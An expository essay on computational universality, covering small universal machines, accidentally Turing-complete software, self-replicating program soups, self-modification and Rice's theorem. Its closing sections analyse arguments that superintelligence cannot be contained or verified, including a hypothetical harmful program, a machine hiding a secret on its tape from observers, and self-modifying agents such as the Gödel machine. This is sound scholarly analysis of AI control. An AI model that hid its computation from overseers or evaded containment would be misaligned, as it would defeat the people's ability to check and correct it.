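Two universal systems can differ enormously in what they can do in practice. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses this point against the argument that people must be able to understand anything an AI could think, since both are in the same computability class. The essay suggests that an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, but that no such ant will ever exist.

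Slow machines also have to be extremely reliable. At an overhead of t⁶, imitating 1,000 steps could take 10¹⁸ steps. If the hardware made one mistake in every 10¹⁵ steps, we would expect about a thousand mistakes. A t² machine on the same hardware would almost certainly finish its million steps without any. The small rule tables do nothing to detect or correct errors. In Rule 110, one wrong cell could disturb a glider, and Cook's construction relies on every glider being correctly spaced.

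Programs for these machines are also very hard to write and read. Turing's first example has four states and three symbols, counting the blank. Cook's simpler recipe, which uses the old unary method, turns it into a cyclic tag system with a list of 390 words, most of them empty, and encodes each symbol as 78 letters. Every letter then becomes a cluster of gliders. A computer can do the translation, but a programmer would have almost no clues for finding a mistake in the resulting row of 0s and 1s. Rojas showed that four instructions are enough for a universal computer, but ordinary processors have many more, largely because the extra instructions make programs shorter and faster.

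## How often universality arises without design

Small universal machines prove that universality can require little machinery, but not that undirected change is likely to reach it. That likelihood depends on what share of the possible rules are universal and on how the process of change moves among them. Mathematicians know the share only for certain families of rules. The other evidence comes from accidentally programmable software and from experiments with random programs.

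### Counting universal rules

Rule 110 is one of the 256 elementary cellular automata. If we swap left and right in its table, we get Rule 124, which does everything Rule 110 does in mirror image. Swapping 0 and 1 instead gives Rule 137, and making both swaps gives Rule 193. At least 4 of the 256 rules, or 1 in 64, are therefore universal.

The number of elementary rules proven universal is only a lower bound on the number that are. Some of the other rules aren't universal (Rule 0 turns every cell to 0 in one step), but for many we don't know. The bound also depends on allowing the repeating background that Cook's proof needs. If we allow only finite patterns, we can't be sure that any elementary rule is universal.

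A similar bound applies to other formats. If a rule table takes b bits, there are 2^b possible tables, so one known universal table means that the universal share is at least 2^−b. For the 32-bit (2,4) machine, this is about 1 in 4.3 billion. Renaming its two states and four symbols and exchanging left and right gives 96 equivalent tables (2 × 24 × 2), which raises the guaranteed share to about 1 in 45 million. Rogozhin's (4,6) machine takes 134 bits, so a single table guarantees a share of only about 1 in 10^40.

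The guarantee shrinks as tables get longer, but universal machines don't necessarily become rarer. Most of the remaining tables could be universal, or hardly any. Proving a rule universal requires finding an encoding, which took years for Rule 110, while proving that it isn't requires ruling out every possible encoding. No algorithm can determine for every cellular automaton whether it is universal.

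Meunier (2014), in *Unraveling simplicity in elementary cellular automata*, showed that many elementary rules lack intrinsic universality, a stricter property than Turing universality that requires a rule to simulate every other cellular automaton block by block. He considered how many bits two people must exchange to predict the middle cell of a row after n steps if each sees only one part of the row. For an intrinsically universal rule, this number must grow in proportion to n, so any rule for which it grows more slowly is ruled out.

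Many rules need far fewer bits. Under Rule 128, for example, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 a step earlier. The middle cell is therefore 1 after n steps only if all 2n + 1 cells that can affect it started as 1s. One person can report in a single bit whether all the cells on their side were 1s, and the other can then work out the answer.

With this test and a related one, Meunier proved that 55 of the 88 elementary rules (counting mirror images and colour swaps as the same rule) are not intrinsically universal. He left the other 33 open, including Rule 110. Some of the 55 might still be able to simulate a Turing machine.

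### Larger rule spaces

Another approach is to ask what share of rules are universal as the rules get larger. Theyssier, in *How Common Can Be Universality for Cellular Automata?* (2005), answered this for captive automata, in which a cell can only take a value that already appears in its neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is large enough (five cells on each side will do), the share that are intrinsically universal tends to 1 as the number of possible values grows.

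The proof starts with a universal captive automaton U that has k values. We then consider a captive automaton with many more values and divide its values into groups of k. A row that contains values from only one group can never acquire values from another, so the rule acts on each group as a separate small automaton. If we choose the rule at random, each group has the same fixed chance p of behaving exactly like U, independently of the others. With g groups, the chance that none of them behaves like U is (1 − p)^g, which tends to zero as g grows.

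However, p is extremely small. With only two values, a neighbourhood of 11 cells has 2,048 possible contents. For all but two of these, a captive rule can output either value, so if U had two values, p would be about 2^−2046. The proof would then guarantee little until there were around 2^2046 values. The true share may rise far sooner, but we can't infer this from the limit.

Captive rules are also rare. Among nearest-neighbour rules with three values, only about 1 in 40,000 is captive, and the fraction tends to zero as the number of values increases. Theyssier proved that almost no unrestricted automaton has a smaller group of two or more values that its rule never leaves, so his argument about captive rules doesn't extend to cellular automata in general.

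In *On Local Symmetries and Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009), Boyer and Theyssier obtained similar results for more familiar families. In a totalistic automaton, a cell's new value depends only on the sum of the values in its neighbourhood. In an outer-totalistic one, such as the Game of Life, it may also depend separately on the cell's own value. For one-dimensional automata of both kinds, the share that is universal tends to 1 as the neighbourhood grows, provided the number of values is fixed and large enough. The proof again relies on many independent places where a universal automaton could appear. For the set of all cellular automata, they wrote that they had "no result (and no intuition)".

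Other families contain no intrinsically universal automata. These include the reversible automata and, more generally, any family in which every configuration has a predecessor. The share of intrinsically universal automata in a family can therefore be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the restrictions on the rules. A physical or biological process would have its own restrictions, so we might learn little about it from a figure for all possible rules.

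*Self-replication and Computational Universality* leaves open what share of all cellular automata can simulate Turing machines, but suggests that the share is plausibly small, or tends to zero, as either the number of values or the neighbourhood size grows while the other stays fixed. The paper draws an analogy with groups in algebra. For some groups, no algorithm can solve a basic question called the word problem, but almost all randomly chosen groups have a structure that makes it solvable.

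Wolfram, by contrast, conjectured that automata in which localised patterns persist and interact are typically universal, and he picked out Rule 110 for this reason. Rule 110 turned out to be universal, which is some evidence for the conjecture, but terms like "typically" are too vague to yield an estimate of how common universality is.

### Counting emulations

Riedel and Zenil (2015), in *Cross-boundary Behavioural Reprogrammability Reveals Evidence of Pervasive Universality*, tried to estimate by experiment how common universality is. They searched for rules that can emulate other rules when each cell is replaced with a block of cells. For example, Rule 94 can emulate Rule 90 if 0 becomes 00, 1 becomes 11, and Rule 94 takes two steps for each step of Rule 90.

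Rule 90 makes a cell 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Rule 94 makes a cell 0 if the three cells centred on it are 000, 101 or 111, and 1 otherwise. The block code doubles each cell, so 110 becomes 111100. One step of Rule 94 turns the middle four cells into 0011, and a second step turns the middle two of those into 11. This pair stands for 1, which is what Rule 90 gives for the middle cell of 110, because its neighbours are 1 and 0.

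Riedel and Zenil searched three rule spaces, with 16, 256 and 65,536 rules, and found that the average rule could emulate more of the others as they used longer blocks. They took this as evidence that the share of reprogrammable rules tends to 1 and that universality is "pervasive".

That conclusion goes well beyond the counts, because it assumes that the encodings they didn't search behave like those they did. It also matters which rules a rule can emulate. Rule 90 is so regular that Meunier's two people need only a fixed number of bits to predict it, so emulating even a hundred rules like it would be no sign of universality. Emulating Rule 110 alone would prove a rule universal. By Meunier's theorem, at least 55 of the 88 distinct elementary rules can't be intrinsically universal, however long the blocks are.

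Zenil and Riedel (2016) turned such counts into a confidence score in a later paper, *Asymptotic Intrinsic Universality and Reprogrammability by Behavioural Emulation*. If a machine can emulate x different machines of its own size, its score is ax/(ax + 1), where a is a chosen "degree of belief" between 0 and 1. They also compared busy beavers, the halting machines that run longest or write most on a blank tape, with random Turing machines of the same size. The busy beavers could emulate more machines on average, and Zenil and Riedel presented this as evidence for a conjecture that busy beavers are universal.

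The difference is interesting, but we shouldn't read the score as a probability. When a = 1, any nine emulations give a score of 0.9, even if none of the emulated machines can do anything complicated.

### Software that became programmable by accident

Programmers have found universality in many systems whose designers didn't intend it. The web page *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists examples including image formats, typesetting features and card games. To be programmable, such a system needs storage, a way to make its next step depend on what is stored, and a way to keep going.

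One example of universality without design is `mov`, an x86 instruction that copies a value from one place to another. To check whether two numbers x and y are equal, a program can write 0 at address x, write 1 at address y, and then read address x. It reads 1 if the numbers are equal, because the second write has replaced the first, and 0 if they are not. The program can then use this result as an address to select one of two stored values. Instead of branching, it carries out both alternatives and sends the unwanted results to a spare location. Copying alone can't make the program repeat, so something else has to send the processor back to the first instruction once it has run the last one.

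A stranger example uses the part of the processor that manages memory. When a program tries to use a page of memory that isn't available, the processor raises a page fault. It can be set up to respond by saving its current state, loading another, and pushing an error code onto a stack, which lowers a number called the stack pointer. If the loaded state's next instruction is on an unavailable page, another fault follows immediately, and the process repeats. If the stack pointer has reached zero, the push fails, and the processor goes to a different state instead. The saved stack pointers therefore serve as storage and the two kinds of fault provide a branch, so the processor can carry out a computation without completing any ordinary instructions.

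The standard Unix commands `find` and `mkdir` can together run Rule 110. `mkdir` creates a directory, and `find` walks through directories and can run a command on those whose names match a pattern. The nested directories record the cells' values, and the pattern matching selects each new value. The process repeats because `find` also visits the directories that `mkdir` has just created. This construction works for rows of any width, but the width must be fixed in advance.

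Some systems need a person to keep them running. Animations in PowerPoint can implement a Turing machine if someone keeps clicking the only active button. In *Magic: The Gathering*, the players have to keep making their only available moves. CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, could run Rule 110 if someone kept clicking the mouse, but *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* reports that by February 2026 the Chrome browser apparently no longer needed the clicks. When a person is needed, they make no decisions, so the system does the computing and the person only supplies the repetition.

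The catalogue concludes that it is hard to write a useful system that isn't Turing-complete. Its examples show that universality is easy to include by mistake, but not how often this happens, because the catalogue lists only successes and several near misses. The JPEG XL image format, for example, nearly qualifies because it can run Rule 110, but only within squares of 1,024 pixels. Some font systems have character-replacement rules that resemble a tag system, but they limit how many times the rules can apply. In arithmetic, the dividing line is unusually clear, because addition of whole numbers is not enough for universality on its own but is enough when combined with multiplication.

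More importantly, software isn't a random sample of possible rules. Its designers deliberately include memory, conditions and repetition because these are useful for other purposes, though they may not have intended the combination to be universal.

### Who supplies the program

In each of these cases, a skilled person worked out the encoding and wrote the program. One could therefore object that this person supplied the computation and that the system only appears to compute.

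We can check whether the encoding does the computing by looking at how much work it takes, as with Rule 110. The `find` and `mkdir` example passes this test easily, because turning a row of cells into directory names takes very little work and the system carries out all the later steps by itself.

Another objection is that only a skilled person would ever find the encoding. This hardly matters in computer security, because attackers have every reason to look for one. They have already built a virtual machine out of the operations of the JBIG2 image format and used it, together with a memory error, to hack dissidents. But the objection is serious for the claim that systems become powerful through undirected change, because a universal system still needs a program.

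To estimate how often universality arises without design, we need cases where working programs appeared without a programmer. Selection can sometimes take the programmer's place. *Computation and Universality* (2013) cites a 2004 paper called *A New Universal Cellular Automaton Discovered by Evolutionary Algorithms*. But someone has to choose the measure of success that an evolutionary algorithm needs, so a better test would have no such measure.

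### Programs that edit one another

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. In each round, or epoch, they paired the programs at random, joined each pair into a 128-byte tape, ran it, then separated the two halves and returned them to the soup. The experiment did not reward programs for any particular behavior.

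The programs were written in BFF, a version of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. BFF has ten instructions. Four move two heads along the tape, two add or subtract one, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two mark the start and end of a loop. The heads move over the same tape that holds the program, so a program can overwrite itself and its partner. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing, so a random program contains two or three instructions on average.

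In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating programs took over the soup within about 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected these takeovers by compressing the soup, because a soup full of copies compresses much better than a random one. One replicator copies itself into the other half of the tape by reading from left to right and writing from right to left. The reversed copy is identical to the original because the program is a palindrome.

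They used several controls to find out where the replicators came from:

| Experiment | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|
| standard, about 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| random start, only 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| one hand-written replicator added, 128 epochs | 22% |
| no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings, about 16,000 epochs | about 50% |

Replicators were probably not present at the start of most runs. Only 3 in 1,000 short runs ended in a takeover, even though a single added replicator took over about a fifth of the time. Random mutation wasn't necessary for replicators to arise. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that they arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another.

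Similar results appeared in other languages. In almost all runs with a version of the language Forth, replicators took over within 1,000 epochs, partly because a single byte could copy itself. In runs with the instructions of the Z80, a real processor, early replicators used the stack to copy themselves. Later ones replaced them by using a faster instruction that copies whole blocks of memory.

### Random search as a control

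Even with the controls, the 2024 experiments could detect replicators only after a takeover, so they couldn't separate the appearance of a replicator from its spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a direct test. They run a candidate program next to random bytes, then run its offspring next to new random bytes, and so on for five generations. They do this nine times and check whether at least 48 of the 64 bytes agree across enough of the results.

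They then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first replicator. They mainly used a slightly different version of BFF, but reported very similar results for others.

| Source of programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| programs editing one another | 5,000,000 |
| random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| random bytes, with the frequencies that BFF programs write | 1,700,000 |
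| random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| the same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can place the two heads exactly one program apart. With it, random sampling needed about fifty times fewer programs than interaction did. (The paper gives a factor of about 25, apparently because it compares the 94,000 programs with 2.5 million interactions, each of which produces two programs.)

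Sampling whole new programs changes far more bytes than an interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried gradual mutation. When they changed only one byte in 200 at each step and chose the new bytes from the best distribution, they needed 1.9 million programs, still fewer than interaction required. They concluded that interaction between BFF programs isn't an unusually powerful way to search. Replicators can't spread without it, though, because programs have to interact to overwrite one another.

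This weakens the 2024 explanation, but random search did better only when someone had tuned it. With all bytes equally likely, even sampling whole new programs was about six times slower than interaction. Gradual mutation was far slower, needing 440 million programs when it changed one byte in 100, roughly the rate of change under interaction. Knierim and colleagues used their knowledge of which bytes were instructions and how the heads worked to choose the better distributions, while interaction found a useful one without that knowledge.

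They also tested whether replicators arise by combining shorter pieces of copied code, somewhat as complex organisms evolve from simpler ones. Blocking most such combinations delayed the first replicators only slightly but stopped them from taking over. Even when copying was banned and programs could change bytes only by adding or subtracting one, 40% of runs produced a replicator within 50 million epochs.

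The second paper comes from the same group at Google and shares two authors with the first, so it isn't an independent replication. According to both papers, working programs can appear in a random soup without a programmer.

### Universality and replication

These experiments are stronger as a reply to the objection about programmers than as evidence that universality arises by itself. Only the programs in the soup changed, not the meanings of the instructions. Brainfuck is Turing-complete, and BFF keeps its loops and arithmetic, so the instruction set was universal from the start, given an unlimited tape.

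The programs that took over also made little use of this universality. They only had to copy themselves, which is much simpler than simulating an arbitrary machine. On the Intel 8080, another real processor, the program that took over was two bytes repeated. Similarly, in Walter Fontana's earlier experiments with the lambda calculus, random functions acted on one another, and the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, often took over.

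A universal instruction set does not guarantee that replicators will appear. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a Turing-complete language with one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or negative. No replicators appeared after billions of executions. When the researchers added one, it often took over quickly, so replicators were possible but unlikely to arise by chance.

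Replicators probably failed to appear in SUBLEQ because they are too long to arise easily by chance. The shortest one the researchers could write has 60 bytes. They also designed a variant of the language with a 25-byte replicator, but none appeared in that variant either. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, the chance of getting them in one random attempt would be about 1 in 10^60. In the Forth version, where one byte is enough, the chance is 1 in 256. All these languages have close to the minimum number of instructions, so that number is a poor predictor of whether replicators will emerge.

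In some universal systems, self-replication is impossible. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* describes a cellular automaton with many moving heads, each of which can work as a Turing machine and carry out any computation on its own stretch of tape. The heads mark the cells they visit, and a head halts if it reaches a cell that another has marked. This prevents the heads from passing information to one another, so no pattern can build working copies of itself.

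The paper suggests that self-replication may nevertheless be more common among cellular automata than universality, because it is probably a weaker requirement. If so, finding replicators in a random system would not be good evidence that the system is universal. A more direct test would start with rules that are not universal, let the rules themselves change, and check whether they became universal. Neither of the BFF papers attempted this.

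## What self-modification adds to computing power

The programs in the BFF soup rewrote one another, but their instruction set was already universal. To isolate the effect of self-modification, we can start with a device that isn't universal and look for what it lacks. A device that can make only one trivial kind of edit can become universal if it keeps applying that edit to its own output. Once a system is universal, rewriting itself doesn't let it compute any new functions, though it may compute the old ones much faster.

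### A trivial edit in a loop

We can write down everything about a Turing machine at a given moment as one line of text, with the current state in brackets before the scanned symbol. For the (15,2) machine, started in state 1 on a blank tape, the first seven lines are:

```
[1]c
c[2]c
cb[3]c
c[7]bc
[7]cbc
[8]ccbc
[9]cbcbc
```

A small edit turns each line into the next. It replaces the state and the symbol after it, moves the bracket one place, and adds a blank if the bracket runs off the end. A device that makes this edit has to find the bracket, look up one of 29 rules and change a few characters. It always finishes, so it can't be universal by itself. But if we keep feeding its output back in, it runs a universal machine step by step.

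The loop has to meet three conditions:

1. The line can grow without a fixed limit.
2. Nobody has set a limit on the number of rounds in advance.
3. What each edit does depends on what it reads, including the results of earlier edits.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A loop that reads the last symbol of its record and appends the opposite one meets all three, but it only writes alternating 0s and 1s. The edit must also follow suitable rules, such as those of a small universal machine.

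Kleene's normal form theorem, named after the American logician Stephen Kleene, makes the second condition precise. A function is primitive recursive if we can compute it using only loops whose number of rounds is settled before they begin. The theorem states that for any program e and input x,

e(x) = U(the smallest y for which T(e, x, y) is true)

where T and U are primitive recursive and the same for every program. The number y encodes the full record of a run that halts, much like the list of lines above. T checks that the record starts correctly, that each line follows from the one before, and that the last line is a halt. U reads the result from the last line. Every computation therefore needs at most one search of unlimited length, and everything else in it is bounded.

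We can't do without that search. Running e on x for n steps, with n given, is primitive recursive, but running e on x until it halts is not. More generally, no programming language in which every program halts can contain its own interpreter. If one did, we could write a program that takes a number n, interprets the n-th program on input n, and adds 1 to the result. This program would have some number k, and its result on input k would have to be one more than itself.

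Garrison (2024), in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, gives two requirements instead of three. The system must keep its state from one step to the next, and it must have reliable access to its earlier states. He claims these are necessary and sufficient. His proof of sufficiency assumes the system can apply a universal machine's rules at every step, so it still needs the right rules. The claim of necessity seems too strong, because he requires access to any earlier state. An ordinary Turing machine can be universal even though it overwrites its tape and may have no way to recover what was there.

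### Records that only grow

Garrison's construction also shows that a system doesn't have to overwrite anything. The system logs each write as an entry with the square, the symbol and the time. To read a square, it looks up the latest entry for that square. If the log contains "square 3, symbol 1, step 5" and "square 3, symbol 0, step 9", then square 3 holds a 0 at step 10, and the older entry stays in the log.

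This takes extra memory because the log gets longer with every write, even if the simulated machine only moves back and forth between two squares. Garrison puts the memory overhead at a logarithmic factor, which can't be right for a machine that runs for a long time on a short stretch of tape.

The same result is much older for Turing machines. A non-erasing machine can write on blank squares but can never change a symbol. According to Neary and Woods, Shannon proved that such machines can simulate all others but never published the proof. Hao Wang then proved it for machines with only two symbols, and Minsky found another proof. Instead of erasing, the machine can copy the whole line of symbols further along the tape after each simulated step, making the latest change in the copy. It can leave a blank next to each symbol and fill it to mark that symbol as copied.

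Forbidding a universal machine to erase makes its rules only slightly more complicated. Liudmila Pavlotskaya and Maurice Margenstern measured this for two-symbol machines by counting "colours", the different combinations of symbol read, symbol written and direction that occur in a machine's rules. The minimum is three colours for an ordinary universal machine and five for a non-erasing one. They also counted the rules that move the head in the less common direction, and found a minimum of two for ordinary universal machines and three for non-erasing ones.

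A system that keeps adding notes and rereading them, without ever changing what it has written, can compute anything that a system free to rewrite itself can.

### Loops that fall short

Many systems that change themselves fail one of the three conditions. For example, a controller that keeps adjusting a thousand 16-bit settings and has no other memory has 2^16,000 possible configurations, so it remains a finite automaton however long it runs. The limit comes from the total amount of information the settings can hold, not from how many settings there are. A two-counter machine stores only two numbers, but it can be universal because they can grow without limit.

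A cap on the number of revisions also prevents universality if each revision is certain to finish, because the whole process must then finish too, and a universal machine must be able to run programs that never halt. This holds even if the cap depends on the input, as long as the system can always compute the cap before it begins. But a cap does not prevent universality if a single revision can run an arbitrary program with no time limit.

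In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) describe how easily a designer can remove such a cap. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of work on each input, so it always finishes. If a designer puts the network in an open-ended loop to make an agent, the agent may never finish. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the loop into a final state after a set number of steps, which guarantees that it finishes but rules out universality.

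The third condition explains why self-modification matters so much in Rojas's computer, whose only instructions are load, store, add one and jump unconditionally. If its programs could not alter themselves, they would run the same instructions in the same order whatever the data were. After any number of steps, each memory cell would hold some original value plus a fixed number, and no program could even test whether a number is zero. When a program can write a computed address into a later instruction, the data affects what happens next, and the computer is universal only because its programs can do this.

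### Rewriting a system that is already universal

Self-modification doesn't let a system compute anything that a fixed program can't. However many times a program rewrites itself, the machine's fixed rules determine each rewrite from the program's current text and data. We can therefore write a second program that stores the first as data, interprets it, and updates the stored copy whenever the first would have changed itself. The second program never alters its own instructions, yet it gives the same answers. If some of the new code comes from outside, such as from a user, the second program can take that code as input.

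*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) extends this conclusion to all physical machines. As far as we know, a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, though perhaps very slowly. An intelligent machine that used all the resources of physics could therefore compute more efficiently, but it could not compute anything that Turing machines can't. This argument assumes a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, which is well supported but, like the original, not provable.

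Self-modification can still greatly reduce the number of steps a computation takes. A program that multiplies by repeated addition needs a million additions to multiply 1,000,000 by 1,000,000. If it replaces that routine with long multiplication, it needs only 49 single-digit multiplications. A program can also rewrite itself to do a different task, which amounts to giving the underlying universal machine a new program.

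Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives a short proof that a program can't deliberately improve itself. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, and then changes its code so that it can. The original program made that change, so it could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. The proof works only if "can solve" covers everything the program would eventually do, including anything its later versions do. In that sense, a program never gains an ability. But if rewriting itself cuts the time a program needs to solve a problem from a century to a second, the program has improved in the sense most people care about.

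### Programs that use their own text

To improve its own code, a program needs access to that code. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that it can have this without any special help from the machine. For every computable function g of two arguments, there is a program e such that, for every input y,

e(y) = g(e, y).

If we write instructions that refer to "this program's own text", some program will carry them out with its own text filled in.

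This may look impossible, because a program that quoted itself in full would have to contain the quotation inside the quotation, and so on without end. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice, as in this program in the language Python, which prints itself:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program. The second line inserts the template into itself. Python replaces `%r` with the template in quotation marks and `%%` with a single `%`, while `\n` stands for a line break. The output is the same two lines.

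A program can also do other things with its text once it has reconstructed it:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

Here `me` contains all three lines, and the program prints their total length, 67 characters. We could replace the last instruction with any other, as long as we make the same change in the template. For example, the program could print a copy of itself with one number changed, without reading its own code from memory.

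### Von Neumann's universal constructor

John von Neumann used the same idea to design a machine that builds copies of itself in a cellular automaton whose cells have 29 possible values. A constructor is a pattern in the automaton that builds other patterns nearby from a given description. Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, writes C(p) for the constructor C loaded with the program p. If p makes C build C(p), the pattern has reproduced itself.

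Von Neumann's machine uses its description twice, first following it to build a new constructor, then copying it and giving the copy to the new constructor. The copying step is needed because the description can't contain a complete description of itself, for the same reason that the Python program can't quote itself in full.

This constructor is universal in a limited sense. Some patterns have no possible predecessor under the automaton's rules, so no machine can build them. Von Neumann therefore required only that the constructor could build any finite pattern of cells that stay unchanged until an active neighbour disturbs them.

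Von Neumann also claimed that there is a threshold of complexity. Below a critical size, he wrote, machines can only build things simpler than themselves. Above it, if everything is properly arranged, "each automaton will produce other automata which are more complex". The universal constructor supports part of this claim. It can build a machine larger than itself if given a long enough description, and when given a description of C together with some device D, it builds offspring that contain D and can reproduce.

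But the constructor only builds what the description specifies, so a better design has to come from somewhere else, and the construction doesn't explain where. If "more complex" means higher Kolmogorov complexity, a line of machines that develops without outside input can gain very little, because we can specify the n-th machine by describing the first and giving the number n, which takes only about log n extra bits. Reproduction alone doesn't require much complexity. One self-reproducing machine in von Neumann's automaton has 130,622 cells, while Christopher Langton's self-reproducing loop, in an automaton with eight possible values per cell, has 86 and is neither a universal computer nor a universal constructor.

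Dewey instead uses constructors to avoid the overhead of simulation. A universal computer that simulates another machine usually needs extra time for every step. If it can build the other machine and pass the input to it, it needs extra time only for the construction. The total time is then at most T + c, where T is the target machine's running time and c doesn't depend on the input. Dewey demonstrates this with programs for a machine based on Minsky's (7,4) machine. One program writes another onto the tape, then puts the head at the beginning of the new program, in the starting state, so that the new program runs at full speed. He argues that physical machines could do something similar with hardware, but that no present-day computer is flexible enough.

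### Checking a successor

Before a system replaces itself with a new version, we would like to check that the new version behaves properly. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits such checks. The theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as whether the program ever outputs a certain word. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

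The recursion theorem gives a quick proof. Suppose that V is a test that always returns the right answer. Given one program that has the property and another that doesn't, we can write a third that obtains its own text and runs V on it. This program behaves like the one without the property if V returns yes, and like the one with it if V returns no, so V is wrong in either case. Melo and colleagues describe the same construction as an "adversarial model" that contains the code of its own verifier.

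The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the text. Anyone can check whether a machine has more than 100 states, for example, by counting them. Nor does it stop us from proving that a particular program has a property. Melo and colleagues point out that we can build endlessly many safe programs out of parts and operations that we have already proved safe. We can also put a filter after any program that always halts. The filter checks each output and replaces unacceptable ones with a harmless default. (Someone still has to write the check, which may be the hardest part.)

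Questions about bounded runs are decidable too, because we can try every possible input. This quickly becomes impractical. An input of 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a guarantee for one finite system isn't enough if the system may later change into another. By a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement is true in every finite structure. But this theorem, like Rice's, is a limit on general tests. A filter that works for every program that halts works regardless of the program's size.

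He also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, which he treats as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, for certain rules and properties, no algorithm can always tell whether a program and its successor either both have the property or both lack it. He infers that no algorithm can determine whether the successor has the property even when we know that the current program does, but this doesn't follow. In his own example, the property is halting on every input, and every successor halts on at most one input. No successor has the property, so an algorithm that always answers no is always right.

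The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose the current program prints a description of a Turing machine, and its successor will run that machine and then do something unsafe. The current program is safe, but the successor is safe only if the machine never halts.

A system can have a lasting guarantee of safety even if its behaviour never stops changing. For example, a program could print the number 1 and replace itself with one that prints 2, which replaces itself with one that prints 3, and so on. Its behaviour changes at every step, but we can easily prove that it will only ever print numbers. Gumbau Mezquita therefore goes too far in concluding that a system can have such a guarantee only once its behaviour has stopped changing.

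### The containment argument

The best-known use of these results is an argument about advanced AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The paper considers a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then harms humans if T halts. A test that could determine whether any given program is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test exists.

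This proof is correct, but it concerns arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that engineers routinely prove things about particular programs. Similarly, we can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues partly anticipate this reply. They assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate a universal Turing machine and that its possible inputs include every program. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every input whether even one such machine will cause harm. They also reject formal verification, arguing that it works only for restricted classes of programs and that a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language. But programmers write nearly all software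 in such languages, including formally verified software. And as CSER points out, designers could build a capable system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. People can likewise follow any program with pencil and paper but choose which ones to follow.

The argument also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment, which requires a control strategy to stop every harmful run and allow all the others. If the strategy may also stop some harmless runs, it can block any program that it can't prove safe. In their proof, harm is an explicit operation, so a supervisor wouldn't need to predict it. It could run the program one step at a time and stop just before that operation. This wouldn't work if harm came from the later effects of outputs that looked harmless, but then the difficulty would be recognising harm, which has little to do with the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues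 accept that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero.

They also use Rice's theorem to argue that we could not determine whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox objects that the theorem covers only what a machine computes, while intelligence probably also depends on speed. We can make any fast machine arbitrarily slow without changing its answers, so any property that depends on meeting a time limit falls outside the theorem. Containment might fall outside it too, because a machine could write a secret on its tape, where anyone watching would see it, and erase it before producing a harmless answer. Fox has found a gap in the proof, but he doesn't show that a test for either property exists, and he expects containment to be undecidable anyway.

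### Proof or testing before each change

A self-modifying system can avoid Rice's theorem by accepting only changes it can prove are improvements. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system, the Gödel machine, in 2003. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as searching for proofs about its own code and making a change once it has proved that the change increases its expected utility, a measure of how well it will achieve its goal. In principle it can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher. It doesn't need a test that works for every program, because it rejects any change for which it finds no proof.

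The machine may therefore miss real improvements that it can't prove. Yampolskiy describes a related obstacle, Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. This matters when the machine builds a successor that will make its own decisions by proof. If the successor uses the same formal system, the machine can't in general prove that the successor's proofs can be trusted. Another obstacle is the procrastination paradox. If a change would be just as good tomorrow as today, the machine may be able to justify postponing it, and do the same again the next day.

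Yampolskiy includes the Gödel machine among methods that search possible programs by brute force. These methods are guaranteed to find a better program if one exists, but they take far too long to be practical.

The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and edit software. In each round it selects some agents as parents, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents, adds some to the archive and discards the rest. Keeping an archive, instead of only the best agent so far, lets the system explore several lines of development at once.

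Testing is much more practical than proof, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Two programs can produce the same output on every test and differ on the next input, and no finite set of tests can rule this out for arbitrary programs. The system's agents can edit their own code, but not the procedures that select parents and maintain the archive, which are fixed.

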